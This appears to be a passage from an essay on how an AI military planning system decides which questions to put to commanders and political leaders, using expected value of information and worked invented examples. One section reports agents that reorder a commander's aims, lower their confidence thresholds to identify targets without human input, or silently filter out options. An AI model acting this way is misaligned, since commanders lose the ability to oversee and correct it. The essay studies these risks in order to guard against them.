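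Even a small chance of persistent error makes repeating a question much less useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the officer has misunderstood the question and gets every answer wrong, and that otherwise each answer has an independent 4% chance of being wrong. The overall error rate is still about 5%, but two "yes" answers are now worth nothing, because the same misunderstanding is too likely to have produced both. However many times the question is repeated, the answers can't be worth more than 0.38.

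Researchers understand independent errors much better than persistent ones. If a program can repeat a test and get independent results, the problem reduces to one without errors, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains, but this reduction does not work for persistent errors.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) presents a method for choosing questions when the answers may be wrong. The method treats each combination of a truth and a pattern of errors as a separate possibility, with a fixed answer to every question. It groups the possibilities by the decision each would lead to, and stops asking once only one group is left. To choose a question, it weights each pair of possibilities from different groups by the product of their probabilities. It then picks the question whose answer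 is expected to eliminate the most total weight, where a pair's weight is eliminated if the answer rules out at least one of the two possibilities. Javdani and colleagues later extended this method to cases where more than one decision would be acceptable.

After the officer's first "yes", either the agreement permits entry and the officer understood the question (83%), or it forbids entry and the officer misunderstood (17%). Asking the same question again scores zero because the officer would say "yes" in both cases. Asking for the clearance number scores the maximum if an officer who was thinking of the wrong zone would have no number to give.

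Golovin and colleagues also tested several methods on 1,000 simulated people who chose between gambles and sometimes made mistakes. The task was to work out which of four economic theories each person followed. Myopic EVOI did significantly worse than choosing questions at random, probably because one unreliable answer rarely changed which theory looked most likely, so most questions seemed worthless. Information gain beat random choice, and a fast version of the new method beat both. When the details of each theory were also uncertain, information gain came out slightly ahead.

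The guarantee on the number of questions may not hold, because it relies on an early version of Golovin and Krause's theorem that later turned out to be faulty. The experiment doesn't depend on it.

### Asking differently instead of asking again

Rewording a question helps when the wording caused the mistake. "May the ship sail within 12 nautical miles of the coast?" is less likely to be misunderstood than "May the ship enter their waters?" Rewording doesn't help if the officer is reading from an outdated list of agreements.

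To check an answer, the system could ask someone else, provided the second person has a different source. Asking two officers who use the same list is little better than asking one officer twice. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) considers a source that is cheaper than an expert, reliable on some kinds of case and consistently wrong on others, such as junior doctors who may diagnose common illnesses well but miss rare ones. The paper's program learns to predict where the cheaper source will disagree with the expert, and sends only those cases to the expert. It is designed mainly to avoid predicting agreement where there is none, because the cheaper source's errors would then go uncorrected.

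A headquarters rarely has enough past cases to learn such a pattern, but its staff can apply the principle themselves. For example, the liaison officer could answer questions about routine transits, and a legal adviser could answer those about agreements signed since the war began.

The system can also ask about something that would follow if the answer were true. For example, if the agreement permits entry, there should be a clearance number, an expiry date and perhaps a coastguard station to notify. Suppose an officer who understood the question can always supply the number and one who misunderstood never can. Then the original question and the follow-up are together worth 1.9, more than two independent answers would be worth. The follow-up also uses up less goodwill than asking a busy official the same thing twice.

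### Answers that leave something out

Many replies are correct but incomplete. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of replies to a wrong plan, compared with 7% for a simulated user. The 321 human replies were about 24 characters long, excluding spaces and punctuation, and gave 1.4 facts on average. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, so real operators may be more forthcoming, or less if they are busier. After up to two revisions, 7.6% of plans were still infeasible with people and 6.1% with the simulated user. The missing facts seem to have delayed feasible plans more than they prevented them, but a commander may not have time for two more drafts.

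Suppose an officer rejects a draft plan with "That won't work." The system assigns a 60% probability that the reason is a closed bridge, 30% that it is a missing fuel truck and 10% that it is an unavailable escort. Fixing the wrong problem loses 10, so fixing the most likely one has an expected loss of 4. A follow-up question that identifies the reason would avoid that loss and is therefore worth 4. The system should list the three possibilities so that a 24-character reply can still be a complete answer.

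The system also needs a response model to interpret a vague answer. Suppose the political leader who had to trade damaged ships against days of delay replies, "Spare the ships where you can." If the leader would say this whatever a ship was worth to them, the system learns nothing. But suppose the chance of this reply is 90% if a ship is worth 15 days, 60% if it is worth 5, and 30% if it is worth 2. The expected worth of a ship then rises from 7.3 days to 9.5. Plan B is better only above 10 days, so the system should still choose plan A.

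The reply has not changed the decision, but it has made the choice closer. The value of asking whether a ship is worth more than 10 days has therefore risen from 1.67 days to 2.5. A vague answer can be a good reason to ask a further, more precise question, if the respondent can answer it.

### Leaders who want options before they state aims

Political leaders often can't say what they want until they know what achieving it would require. Davidson (2013) argues in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* that US military planning is designed around guidance that presidents don't give, and so fails to produce the options they need. *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance* (Friend and Karlin, 2020) quotes a senior officer who summarized the problem in 2015 as "We want objectives, they want options."

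*Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) explains why military planners and presidents need different things first. Planners want a clear aim, because working out the forces and supplies for even one workable plan takes weeks. Presidents want to know the risks and likely results of each option before they commit to an aim. A president asked "What is your objective?" at the start of a crisis is therefore likely to give a vague answer, however important the question is.

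A planning system should expect this and attach rough options to the question. In 2013, after two years of planning for Syria, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the Senate a short letter with five options, each with its own aim, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues think many civilians had been waiting for a document like this. It gave people something definite to accept or reject, though it didn't settle what to do about Syria.

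Leaders may also leave an aim unstated on purpose. According to Davidson and colleagues, presidents and their staff may put off a formal request for military options because they fear leaks. Officials in the George W. Bush administration expected a request for options on Darfur to reach the press at once, and never made it. On Syria, White House officials were reluctant to choose a course because they would have had to give up some control to the agencies carrying it out.

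Leaders can also change their aims after stating them. Majalla's *Frustrations at the White House and the Pentagon* reports that planners working on Syria complained that the administration set ambitious goals, then wavered once it saw what they would require. An aim stated before anyone has worked out what it would require is therefore weaker evidence than one stated afterwards. Leaders may also state several aims at once. *Why the US Needs A Clearly Defined War Strategy* (Davis, 2026), an opinion piece, accuses the US administration of doing this in its war in the Persian Gulf.

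The system should treat a change of mind differently from a mistake. If an officer whose answers each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong says "yes" and then "no", the two answers cancel out. But if a leader does the same because the aim has changed, the second answer replaces the first. Friend and Karlin advise leaders to say when new guidance overrides old. If leaders don't do this, the system may have to ask.

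Even a reliable answer becomes less certain over time. Suppose the system knows for certain that the third state permits entry today, but each day there is a 0.5% chance that the state will withdraw permission. After ten days, the chance that permission still stands is 95.1%, just below the 95.2% required to send the ship in. The system should then check again or keep the ship out.

### Is deliberate vagueness noise or an instruction?

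A leader asked whether to supply a northern or a southern port might reply, "Let's see how things develop." The planning system then has to determine whether the leader has failed to answer or has decided to wait.

On one view, a vague answer is noise, and the system should discount it and seek a clear one. According to a 2025 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, political leaders are responsible for deciding on aims and stating them. An excerpt from *Why America Loses Wars*, published by the Modern War Institute, calls understanding the political aim the most important thing in war. Friend and Karlin warn that guidance with too little detail invites ambiguity, and that contradictory guidance leaves officers to decide which request to follow.

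When leaders don't give clear guidance, a general may have to make a political decision without instructions, as happened at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Davidson and colleagues recount that General Norman Schwarzkopf negotiated the ceasefire without clear guidance from the White House. He let the Iraqi army keep flying helicopters, which it then used to kill thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. Nobody suggests that the White House wanted this.

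On the other view, the leader's reply is a real answer, which is to keep both ports available. The cases of Darfur and Syria support this view, because the officials had reasons to avoid a commitment and a clearer question would not have removed those reasons. Pressing for an answer could do harm if the reply leaked or forced a choice too early. Friend and Karlin's advice doesn't rule out this view, since it covers only formal written guidance inside the Department of Defense, not a president's replies in a crisis.

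The two views can lead to different plans. Suppose sending the ship to the right port scores 10, sending it to the wrong one scores 0, and holding it between them scores 7 whichever port the leader chooses. If the leader is equally likely to choose either port, the ship should hold under both views. But if the system is 80% sure that the leader will choose the northern port, going there scores 8 on average. A system that treats the reply as noise would then send the ship north, or ask again if asking lowered the score by less than 2. A system that treats the reply as an instruction would hold the ship and not ask again.

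The system may not know which view is right. If defying a deliberate instruction would add a further loss of 5, the ship should hold whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the vagueness was deliberate. For a political leader in a crisis, that chance will often be higher.

Options can expire during a hold, though. During the two years of planning for Syria, many of the military options became unworkable as the country fragmented. So the system should ask whether to wait: "Should the ship stay within reach of both ports until Thursday? After that it can reach only the southern one." A leader who doesn't want to name a port can still answer this. If the leader agrees, the system has a clear instruction with an end date. If the reply is vague again, the system at least has until Thursday to find someone with the authority to decide.

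Under either view, the system must not treat a vague answer as permission. If the leader says "use your judgement" about the third state's waters, that answer doesn't make the agreement any more likely to permit entry, so the ship should stay out.

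## How military staffs ration a commander's attention

US military staffs ration a commander's attention with a list called the commander's critical information requirements, which contains the information the commander considers critical to making timely decisions. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) describes the list's two parts. Priority intelligence requirements cover the adversary and the environment, such as whether enemy artillery can reach a bridge. Friendly force information requirements cover the commander's own side, such as whether enough trucks have fuel to cross it. The staff proposes items and the commander approves them. Intelligence units then use the list to decide where to look, and subordinate units use it to decide what to report first.

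### Working backwards from a decision

Bolton and Prescott advise staffs to begin with the decisions a commander will probably face, such as committing the reserve, and only then work out what the commander would need to know. The staff can put the result in a decision matrix. The "if" column holds the intelligence requirements, the "and" column holds the friendly force requirements, and the "then" column holds the decision. For the supply convoy on the mined road, one row might be:

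| If | And | Then consider |
|---|---|---|
| The governor will keep the short road open | Engineers have cleared the road of mines | Sending the convoy by the short road |

*Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper from Joint Staff J7, the Pentagon's joint training staff, shows a version in which each condition also has a status, from "not assessed" to "achieved". The commander can see at a glance how close a decision is, but still judges whether and when to make it.

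The matrix works as an informal EVOI test, because an item qualifies only if it bears on a decision. The staff would leave out the question of which relief agency will unload the trucks, however uncertain they are about the answer, because it does not affect the decision in this row. Myopic selection would never pick the questions about the governor and the mines, but an officer filling in the row would list both, because the decision depends on both answers.

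However, the matrix doesn't show how much an answer is worth. Suppose the bridge on another road has a 1% chance of being down, and the losses are the same as for the governor's promise. Checking the bridge is worth 0.1 and checking the promise is worth 2.8, but both qualify for the list.

Bolton and Prescott recommend keeping a long list of questions manageable by giving priority to those about the next decision and the greatest risk to the force. Putting the next decision first makes sense because answers that bear on it will be useless once it is made. Ranking by risk can mislead when the commander can easily avoid the danger without knowing the answer.

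Some commanders have limited how many questions they ask. Baillergeon and Sutherland (2007), in *Decision-Making and the Power of CCIR*, quote General Frederick Franks, who led the US VII Corps in the 1991 Gulf War: "My goal was to limit my questions to six." Franks meant the intelligence questions he wanted his staff to answer, not questions they put to him. Six was a personal goal, so it is not evidence that six is better than four or ten. Baillergeon and Sutherland favor a short list because, they say, people ignore a long one.

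### When to wake the commander

A commander needs to hear about some events that call for no decision, such as the death of a soldier. Staffs keep a separate list of these, often called wake-up criteria or notification requirements. The Joint Staff J7 paper reproduces one headquarters' table of who must be told about each kind of event, with more people told about a major clash with the enemy than about a minor one. The paper recommends specifying who is notified, how quickly, and whether by phone or email.

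Baillergeon and Sutherland quote Field Marshal Montgomery's account of an officer who woke him soon after dawn with a routine situation report. Montgomery replied that his chief of staff would tell him if anything was wrong, and that otherwise he didn't want to know.

An AI planning system needs the same separation between news and questions. If a truck breaks down and the system uses its existing authority to move the load to another truck, someone may need to know, but the system has nothing to ask. Mixing the two would leave the commander less attention for questions.

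### What goes wrong in exercises

Bolton and Prescott found that staffs often misunderstand the list. In exercises, many units had no efficient way to keep it relevant as conditions changed. Headquarters also failed to use it properly to direct intelligence collection and confused it with notification requirements. Some staffs wrote requirements that did not support any decision.

A list can also go out of date when the plan changes. In Warfighter 25-01, a US Army exercise, the 1st Armored Division planned a fast advance, but a difficult river crossing slowed it and gave the enemy time to set up air defences. The division switched to a more deliberate approach, using its artillery to attack the air defences so that its helicopters could destroy the enemy's artillery. This gave the ground brigades room to advance.

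Salerno (2025), a planner in the division, recounts in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* that the division kept updating its questions about the enemy but didn't revisit those about its own forces until after a mid-exercise review. Salerno thinks regular updates would have revealed how much the new approach depended on forward refuelling points for the helicopters. A planning system could avoid this failure by recalculating the value of every question whenever the plan changes.

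Sometimes the staff cannot foresee the commander's decisions. *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* (Spinuzzi, 2007) describes how Colonel Gregory Fontenot took a US brigade to Bosnia in December 1995 to help carry out a peace agreement. Fontenot began with questions linked to expected decisions but soon gave them up. Although he made important decisions every day, he could rarely predict what they would be or when an answer would come. He asked instead about the economy, the population and how effective his brigade was.

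EVOI has the same weakness because it gives no value to a question that would only help with a decision the system hasn't thought of. The Joint Staff J7 paper says that requiring a link to preset decision points is too narrow a test for senior headquarters, which also need information to understand a situation. Spinuzzi adds that a short list is a poor way to deal with information overload, since it can hide the details in which a commander would have noticed a pattern.

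These are good reasons to let a commander read widely, but weaker reasons to ask them more questions, because a commander may learn something from an extra report but has to work to answer an extra question.

### Questions that only the commander can answer

The critical information requirements bring facts to a commander, who then makes the judgement. An AI planning system needs many of the same facts, but it also needs the commander's judgement about what the operation is for, what the force must not do, and which risks are acceptable. Drone reconnaissance can't reveal whether the commander would accept a day's delay to avoid a column of refugees. Franks's six questions took up the time of intelligence units, whereas six questions from an AI planner would take up the commander's own time.

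Staffs usually get these judgements from the commander's planning guidance and from meetings. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, a summary of older US doctrine, describes "in-progress reviews", in which civilian and military leaders discuss planning assumptions and other matters while a plan is still being developed. Some plans go to the defence secretary for review, and others only to a regional commander. These reviews are a good time for an AI planner to ask a batch of questions, because the leaders have the authority to answer and have already set aside the time. In a crisis, though, the next review may come too late.

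The decision matrix helps with decisions above the commander's authority. Bolton and Prescott recommend that the staff identify these decisions in advance and, when the conditions are met, send the higher headquarters an alert with the commander's recommendation. An AI planner could do the same for the approval a convoy needs at a ceasefire line.

### Assumptions in place of answers

When an answer is missing, planners write down an assumption and carry on. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* quotes the definition in JP 5-0, the US military's joint planning doctrine. An assumption is a supposition about the present or future that planners treat as true because they lack the facts. It must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. The last condition resembles the EVOI test, because planners don't need to assume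 anything about the governor's promise if the convoy would take the long road either way.

Unlike a default action, an assumption fixes what the planners believe as well as what they do. This makes it risky for a system that calculates the value of questions. If the system assumes that the governor made the promise, it will choose the short road and calculate that asking has no value, even though there is still a 30% chance that he made no promise. The system should keep its original probability alongside the assumption and use that probability to decide whether to ask.

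People forget to check assumptions too. Salerno's division assessed the operation every day but did not deliberately re-examine the assumptions behind its plan, including those that had led it to put speed first. Salerno wants a regular working group to do this. An AI planner could support the group by listing each assumption with the decisions that depend on it and the evidence that would overturn it. A commander can probably correct a mistake in this list faster than answer an open question about the same assumption.

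An assumption about a leader's aims needs more caution than one about a bridge, because the leader may have left an aim open on purpose. Filling it in could quietly commit the force to something the leader had avoided.

### Removing questions by delegating decisions

A commander can also avoid questions by letting someone else decide. Suppose an AI planner expects to ask 20 times a month whether a delay is acceptable, and 16 of the delays are shorter than 12 hours. If the commander authorizes a logistics officer to accept delays of up to 12 hours, only four questions a month reach the commander. Asking the commander where to set such a limit can therefore be far more useful than asking about any one delay.

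The Joint Staff J7 paper recommends delegating the information requirements along with the decision. A headquarters that delegates a decision but still demands the reports slows its subordinates and distracts itself. Similarly, an AI planner should send its questions about short delays to the logistics officer and not copy them to the commander. Bolton and Prescott say that the choice of what to delegate should depend on the level of risk and the commander's comfort, and that the commander should give clear guidance first. Delegation therefore still takes some of the commander's attention, but the commander can choose when.

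### AI planning systems at the end of 2026

The US military now uses AI agents in several planning staffs. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit began the Thunderforge programme in March 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), Thunderforge's designers wanted it to take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action.

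*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October item in the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that Thunderforge is in use across US Pacific Command and US European Command. In independent testing, planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The item also promoted an e-book from Scale AI, whose marketing page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, gives the same figure. The result covers speed and quality of work, so it does not show how often the teams or their agents misjudged what a commander wanted.

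In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Commanders are to remain in charge of every decision.

Army Cyber Command is also building teams of AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander as saying that, for now, a human is in the loop for all of this work while the command decides which tasks agents can do alone.

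These public descriptions cover who approves an action, but none includes a rule for when an agent should ask a commander a question. Requiring approval for every plan doesn't prevent a system from guessing at the aim behind it.

People can miss such a guess, as happened in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." A question about available resources at the start might have prevented the problem. This is one anecdote about an old model, but people could defer to a newer one in the same way.

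### Priorities that are not in the data

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, argues that better data would not remove the need to ask the commander, because someone with authority has to set priorities and no analysis can discover them. When two aims compete for the same ships, the data may show what each choice would sacrifice, but it can't determine which sacrifice to accept.

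Denzel's team used language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to help define the headquarters' role. The models produced a series of tidy frameworks, and each failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one of the command's roles below another. The planners eventually advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel concludes that staffs should use AI to generate several plausible plans and look for where they fail, because those points need a commander's judgement.

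Comparing draft plans is a useful way to find questions. If one draft protects the port, another protects the airfield, and neither can protect both, the system has found a choice to put to the commander that would not have been visible in a single balanced plan.

Denzel's argument is stronger about authority than about prediction. A system can draft a plan from a commander's past choices, but it should show the priority it predicts as an assumption and ask the commander to confirm it when the choice has serious consequences.

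### Agents that reinterpret their orders

An agent may also change a priority without recognizing the change as a choice. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, points out that agents built on language models break a commander's order into smaller goals, reorder those goals as conditions change, and decide when to seek human input. For example, an agent that remembers that shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour might accept a lower confidence level the next time and identify a target without checking with anyone.

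*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent. The new list would look the same in either case, so outsiders may be unable to tell a sensible change from a misreading. The example suggests that a system that reorders a commander's aims should record why. If the reason is a new reading of the commander's orders rather than a new fact, the system should also ask the commander.

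Davidovic doubts that written rules would solve the problem, because a language model would still have to interpret them. This is too pessimistic about rules that require approval. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that sit between the model and its tools and block certain kinds of action until someone authorizes them. Such a checker can stop a convoy at a ceasefire line however the model interprets the rule. But it can't detect that the model has misinterpreted the convoy's purpose, so Davidovic's concern is still serious for questions about intent.

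A system that filters its own questions can also hide choices. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that when AI selects which options reach a commander, the others disappear without anyone rejecting them. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show alternatives or uncertainty. Doctrine could also have the system list the questions it withheld, with the assumption it made for each, so that a staff officer can review them without disturbing the commander.

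### The case against asking often

Some officers want agents to ask fewer questions. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a 2026 War on the Rocks essay, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates by giving them a clear intent, testing them on real missions, and expecting them to carry on when communications fail. An agent that has to check every doubt with a human is useless behind a jammed link, and one that keeps asking about delegated matters uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. The essay's evidence is thin, since its writer learned to command agents by running a few dozen at home to buy computer hardware, but the point about jammed links doesn't depend on that experience.

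Talbert accepts part of this argument. In missile defence a pause of a few seconds can be fatal, so Talbert would slow the process only when a decision is irreversible and there is time to think, as with a deliberate strike. Wilcox and Metcalf reject the comparison with subordinates because they think command by intent depends on trust, shared understanding and a feel for the troops that software doesn't have.

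The objection is convincing against frequent questions during an operation, but less convincing against questions beforehand. A human subordinate can act alone because the commander has already explained the aim and the limits, and the subordinate has had a chance to ask about them. An AI agent needs that chance more, because it may not notice what it has misunderstood. If a planning system is likely to lose its link at noon, it should ask in the morning how much delay the commander will accept and which lines the convoy must not cross.

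## Ranking six questions from a military planning system

A state has blockaded a strait and is holding several merchant ships. An AI planner is drafting an operation to reopen the strait. It has six questions for the political leaders in charge, who will take only two. The case and all its numbers are invented, so they can show how the methods differ but not what a real headquarters should ask.

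The draft plan already contains an assumption on each point. The last two columns give the loss if the planner keeps a wrong assumption and the loss if the planner drops a correct one.

| Question | Draft assumes | Chance the draft is wrong ($p$) | Loss from keeping it wrongly ($L_1$) | Loss from dropping it wrongly ($L_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: escort ships, or end the blockade? | Escort ships | 0.4 | 50 | 30 |
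| Ceasefire: is one a success if ships are still held? | Yes | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Port: is the allied port open to the force? | Yes | 0.3 | 40 | 20 |
| Trade-off: is it worth taking more risk to save time? | Yes | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Permission: may ships enter a third state's waters? | No | 0.2 | 10 | 200 |
| Route: which of two equally good routes? | Northern | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

One question is whether the leaders want the force only to escort ships or to end the blockade. The draft plans only for escorts. If the leaders want the blockade ended, someone has to assemble a second operation while the blockade goes on, a loss of 50. If the force prepares to end the blockade and the leaders wanted only escorts, it ties up ships and aircraft that others need, a loss of 30. With an estimated probability of 0.4 that the leaders want the blockade ended, keeping the draft has an expected loss of 0.4 ×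 50 = 20, and changing it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 30 = 18. A planner that can't ask should therefore prepare to end the blockade, even though the leaders probably want only escorts. A perfect answer would remove that expected loss of 18.

### What each method would ask

The formulas given earlier produce these scores.

| Question | Information gain | Value of a perfect answer | Minimax regret |
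|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | 0.97 bits | 18 | 30 |
| Ceasefire | 1 bit | 20 | 40 |
| Port | 0.88 bits | 12 | 20 |
| Trade-off | 1 bit | 6 | 12 |
| Permission | 0.72 bits | 2 | 10 |
| Route | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximized information gain would rate the questions about the ceasefire, the trade-off and the route equally, at 1 bit each. If it picked two of the three at random, it would ask about the route two-thirds of the time, and it would never ask about the aim. If the questions are treated as independent, perfect answers to its two questions would be worth 17.3 on average, while perfect answers about the aim and the ceasefire would be worth 38.

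A confidence threshold does no better. A planner that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask five questions, including the useless one about the route. It would skip only the question about permission, because it is exactly 80% sure that there is none. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the planner is 60% sure about the aim and 50% sure about the route, so any threshold that makes it ask about the aim also makes it ask about the route.

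The value of a perfect answer and minimax regret rank the six questions in the same order here, with the ceasefire first and the aim second. This agreement depends on the invented numbers, because minimax regret ignores how likely each mistake is.

Military researchers have tried to improve on information gain by adding priorities. *A Normalized Weighted Entropy Measure for Sensor Allocation Within Simulations* (Ahner, 2009) assigns five sensors to four intelligence questions in an invented battle. The method multiplies the expected fall in uncertainty about each question by a weight that depends on where the commander ranked it. Finding an enemy missile launcher came first, with a weight of 1, and the other three questions had weights of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.12. Ahner concedes that entropy does not measure importance, which the weights are meant to supply, but avoided the expected value of information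 (EVOI) because of the calculation it requires. *Reducing Uncertainty in Effects-Based Operations* (McLamb, 2006), an Air Force thesis, combines information gain and target priority in a similar way, with a worked example of 20 targets and four kinds of intelligence source.

In the strait, weights would at least push the route question to the bottom, but they might not put the right questions at the top. That depends on how the commander ranks them. A commander who ranks questions by how badly things could go would probably put the permission question first, since a mistake there could mean a loss of 200. Ahner's formula gives the first of six questions a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.59. With perfect answers, the permission question would score 0.72 and no other question could score above 0.59, so the planner would use one of its two questions on permission, even though the answer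 is worth 2 at most.

### Allowing for wrong and late answers

So far we have assumed that every answer is correct and immediate. The next table adds an error rate for each question, the chance of a reply in time, and the share of the answer's value that remains when it arrives.

| Question | Error rate | Value after errors | Chance of a reply in time | Share of value left | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
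| Aim | 0.1 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Ceasefire | 0.2 | 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Port | 0.05 | 10.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Trade-off | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Permission | 0.05 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Route | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |

If one answer in ten about the aim is wrong, the planner prepares for the wrong aim one time in ten, which reduces the question's value of 18 by 0.1 × (20 + 18) = 3.8. The ceasefire question loses more, because leaders are likely to answer it vaguely and the planner may misread them, and this moves the aim question into first place. With equal error rates the ceasefire question would have stayed ahead, so the order depends on a judgement about how clearly leaders talk about each subject.

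Delay makes a bigger difference. The planner expects a reply about the ceasefire only a quarter of the time, because the other side could learn from a leaked answer how little it has to concede. But a late answer would keep its full value, since nobody needs it until there is a ceasefire to judge. The leaders will probably answer the question about the aim, but by then the staff will have done some of the work for the wrong operation. The port question is least affected by either missing or late answers, and now ranks first.

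But suppose the staff can find out whether a port is open from harbour notices or the ally's liaison officer 80% of the time. The leaders' answer then matters only in the other 20% of cases, so the question is worth 0.2 × 8.7 = 1.7. If a question must be worth more than 2 to justify asking the leaders, the planner should ask only about the aim and the ceasefire.

These are the same two questions that the perfect-answer column picked, and anyone could have worked out that column in a minute. The extra detail reversed their order and showed that the ceasefire question is barely worth asking, with a net value of 1. Without the staff search, however, the planner would have asked a different pair of questions, about the port and the aim.

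The 1.7 is also an average of two cases. The port question is worth nothing if the search succeeds, but 8.7 again if it fails, which puts it at the top of the list. The planner should therefore ask about the aim at once and hold its second question until the search is over. If the search is quick, waiting adds 0.2 × (8.7 − 3.0), or about 1.1, to the expected value of the second question. The ceasefire question can wait because its answer will be just as useful later.

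### How easily the ranking changes

All these figures are guesses, so the table changes one input at a time to show which ones the advice depends on.

| Input | Assumed | Advice changes | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply about the aim | 80% | Below about 35% | Ask about the ceasefire first |
| Chance of a reply about the ceasefire | 25% | Below about 17% | Drop the ceasefire question |
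| Chance that the staff search settles the port | 80% | Below about 65% | Ask about the port instead of the ceasefire |
| Each loss in the ceasefire decision | 40 | Below about 27 | Drop the ceasefire question |
| Price of a question | 2 | Above 3 | Ask only about the aim |

The aim question's place on the list is fairly secure. It would still be worth 2.3 if both its losses were a third of the assumed size. But modest changes in several inputs would remove the ceasefire question. A staff officer checking this list should therefore spend little time on the aim question and more on whether the leaders would really say anything about a ceasefire.

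The assumed 80% success rate for the staff's search is also worth checking, because the port question becomes worth asking if the true rate is below about 77%. Wang and colleagues assume that an agent knows or has estimates of its chances of finding an answer, and leave the case where it doesn't to future research. A headquarters could replace a guess with a better estimate by recording how often its staff settle such questions without help.

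Some old evidence suggests that trained people can supply the probabilities. *Decision Theory Research* (Kelly and Peterson, 1975) summarizes three years of decision analysis for the US defence department. In one project, Kelly and Peterson trained analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency to give numerical probabilities, then tracked their estimates for 18 months. They report a very high correlation between the estimates and what happened. This is encouraging for the port, which is either open or closed. It is weaker support for the 40% on the aim, because the analysts were forecasting events, and the leaders may not have decided on their aim yet.

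Delay in asking matters as well as delay in answering. Gulati and colleagues found that on short tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal kept only a quarter of its value once 30% of the work was done. If answers lost value at the same rate in military planning, the question about the aim would be worth 2.8 at that point, slightly less than the one about the ceasefire. The loss may be smaller there, since loading fuel and repairing ships are useful for either aim, but the system still has no reason to delay the question.

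### Ranking again after each reply

The scores treat the six questions as separate, but the first two are related. Leaders who want the blockade ended will probably want the captive ships back too. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they would reject a ceasefire with ships still held if they choose to end the blockade, and a 20% chance if they choose escorts. Given the 40% chance that they want the blockade ended, the overall chance of rejection is the 50% in the first table.

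A correct answer about the aim now makes the ceasefire question pointless. If the answer is "end the blockade", the leaders would almost certainly reject such a ceasefire, by the planner's estimate. If it is "escort ships", their response is still uncertain, and a perfect answer about the ceasefire would be worth 8. But the leaders' answers to that question are wrong or misread 20% of the time, which is just enough to reduce its value to zero.

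The aim question is also worth more than the table showed, because its answer improves both decisions. Its value before accounting for errors and delay is 32.4, not 18. So the planner should ask about the aim, wait for the reply, and rank the remaining questions again. If the reply comes and the staff have settled the port, no remaining question reaches the threshold of 2, and the planner should stop asking. If no reply comes, the ceasefire question is still worth 3.0.

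The system could combine both questions into one by asking the leaders to choose among three outcomes: escorted ships, a ceasefire with ships still held, or an end to the blockade. But leaders who don't want to discuss the ceasefire might then ignore the whole message. If the chance of a reply fell to 25% for both parts, the combined question would be worth 5.1 on the original scores, or 3.1 after the deduction for asking, compared with 5.8 for two separate questions. Combining them is a good idea only if the leaders would answer the first part and skip the second.

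If the leaders will meet only once, the planner has no chance to rank again and has to send its questions as a batch.

### Why the permission question ranks last

Asking about permission to enter the third state's waters is worth nothing, even though entering without it is the worst mistake in the first table, with a loss of 200. The planner can avoid that loss by staying out. A "yes" could save only a detour worth 10, and there is a 20% chance that the permission exists. As in the earlier supply ship example, a 5% error rate is then enough to make a "yes" too unreliable to act on.

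This result holds only while staying out is safe. Suppose the enemy mines part of the open channel, so that a needless detour through it means a loss of 150 instead of 10. If the answer came at once, the permission question would be worth 20.5 even with the 5% error rate, more than any other question on the list. Its value exceeds the threshold of 2 once the loss from a needless detour passes about 53. The planner should therefore recalculate the permission question's value whenever something happens to the safe option. It could easily overlook this if it treated a report of mines in the channel only as news about the route.

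The result also depends on the planner taking the safe option. If someone had configured it to use the shortest path unless told otherwise, the ship would go through the third state's waters, with an expected loss of 160. Asking would help, but changing the default would help more, because it would reduce the loss to 2 without taking up anyone's time.

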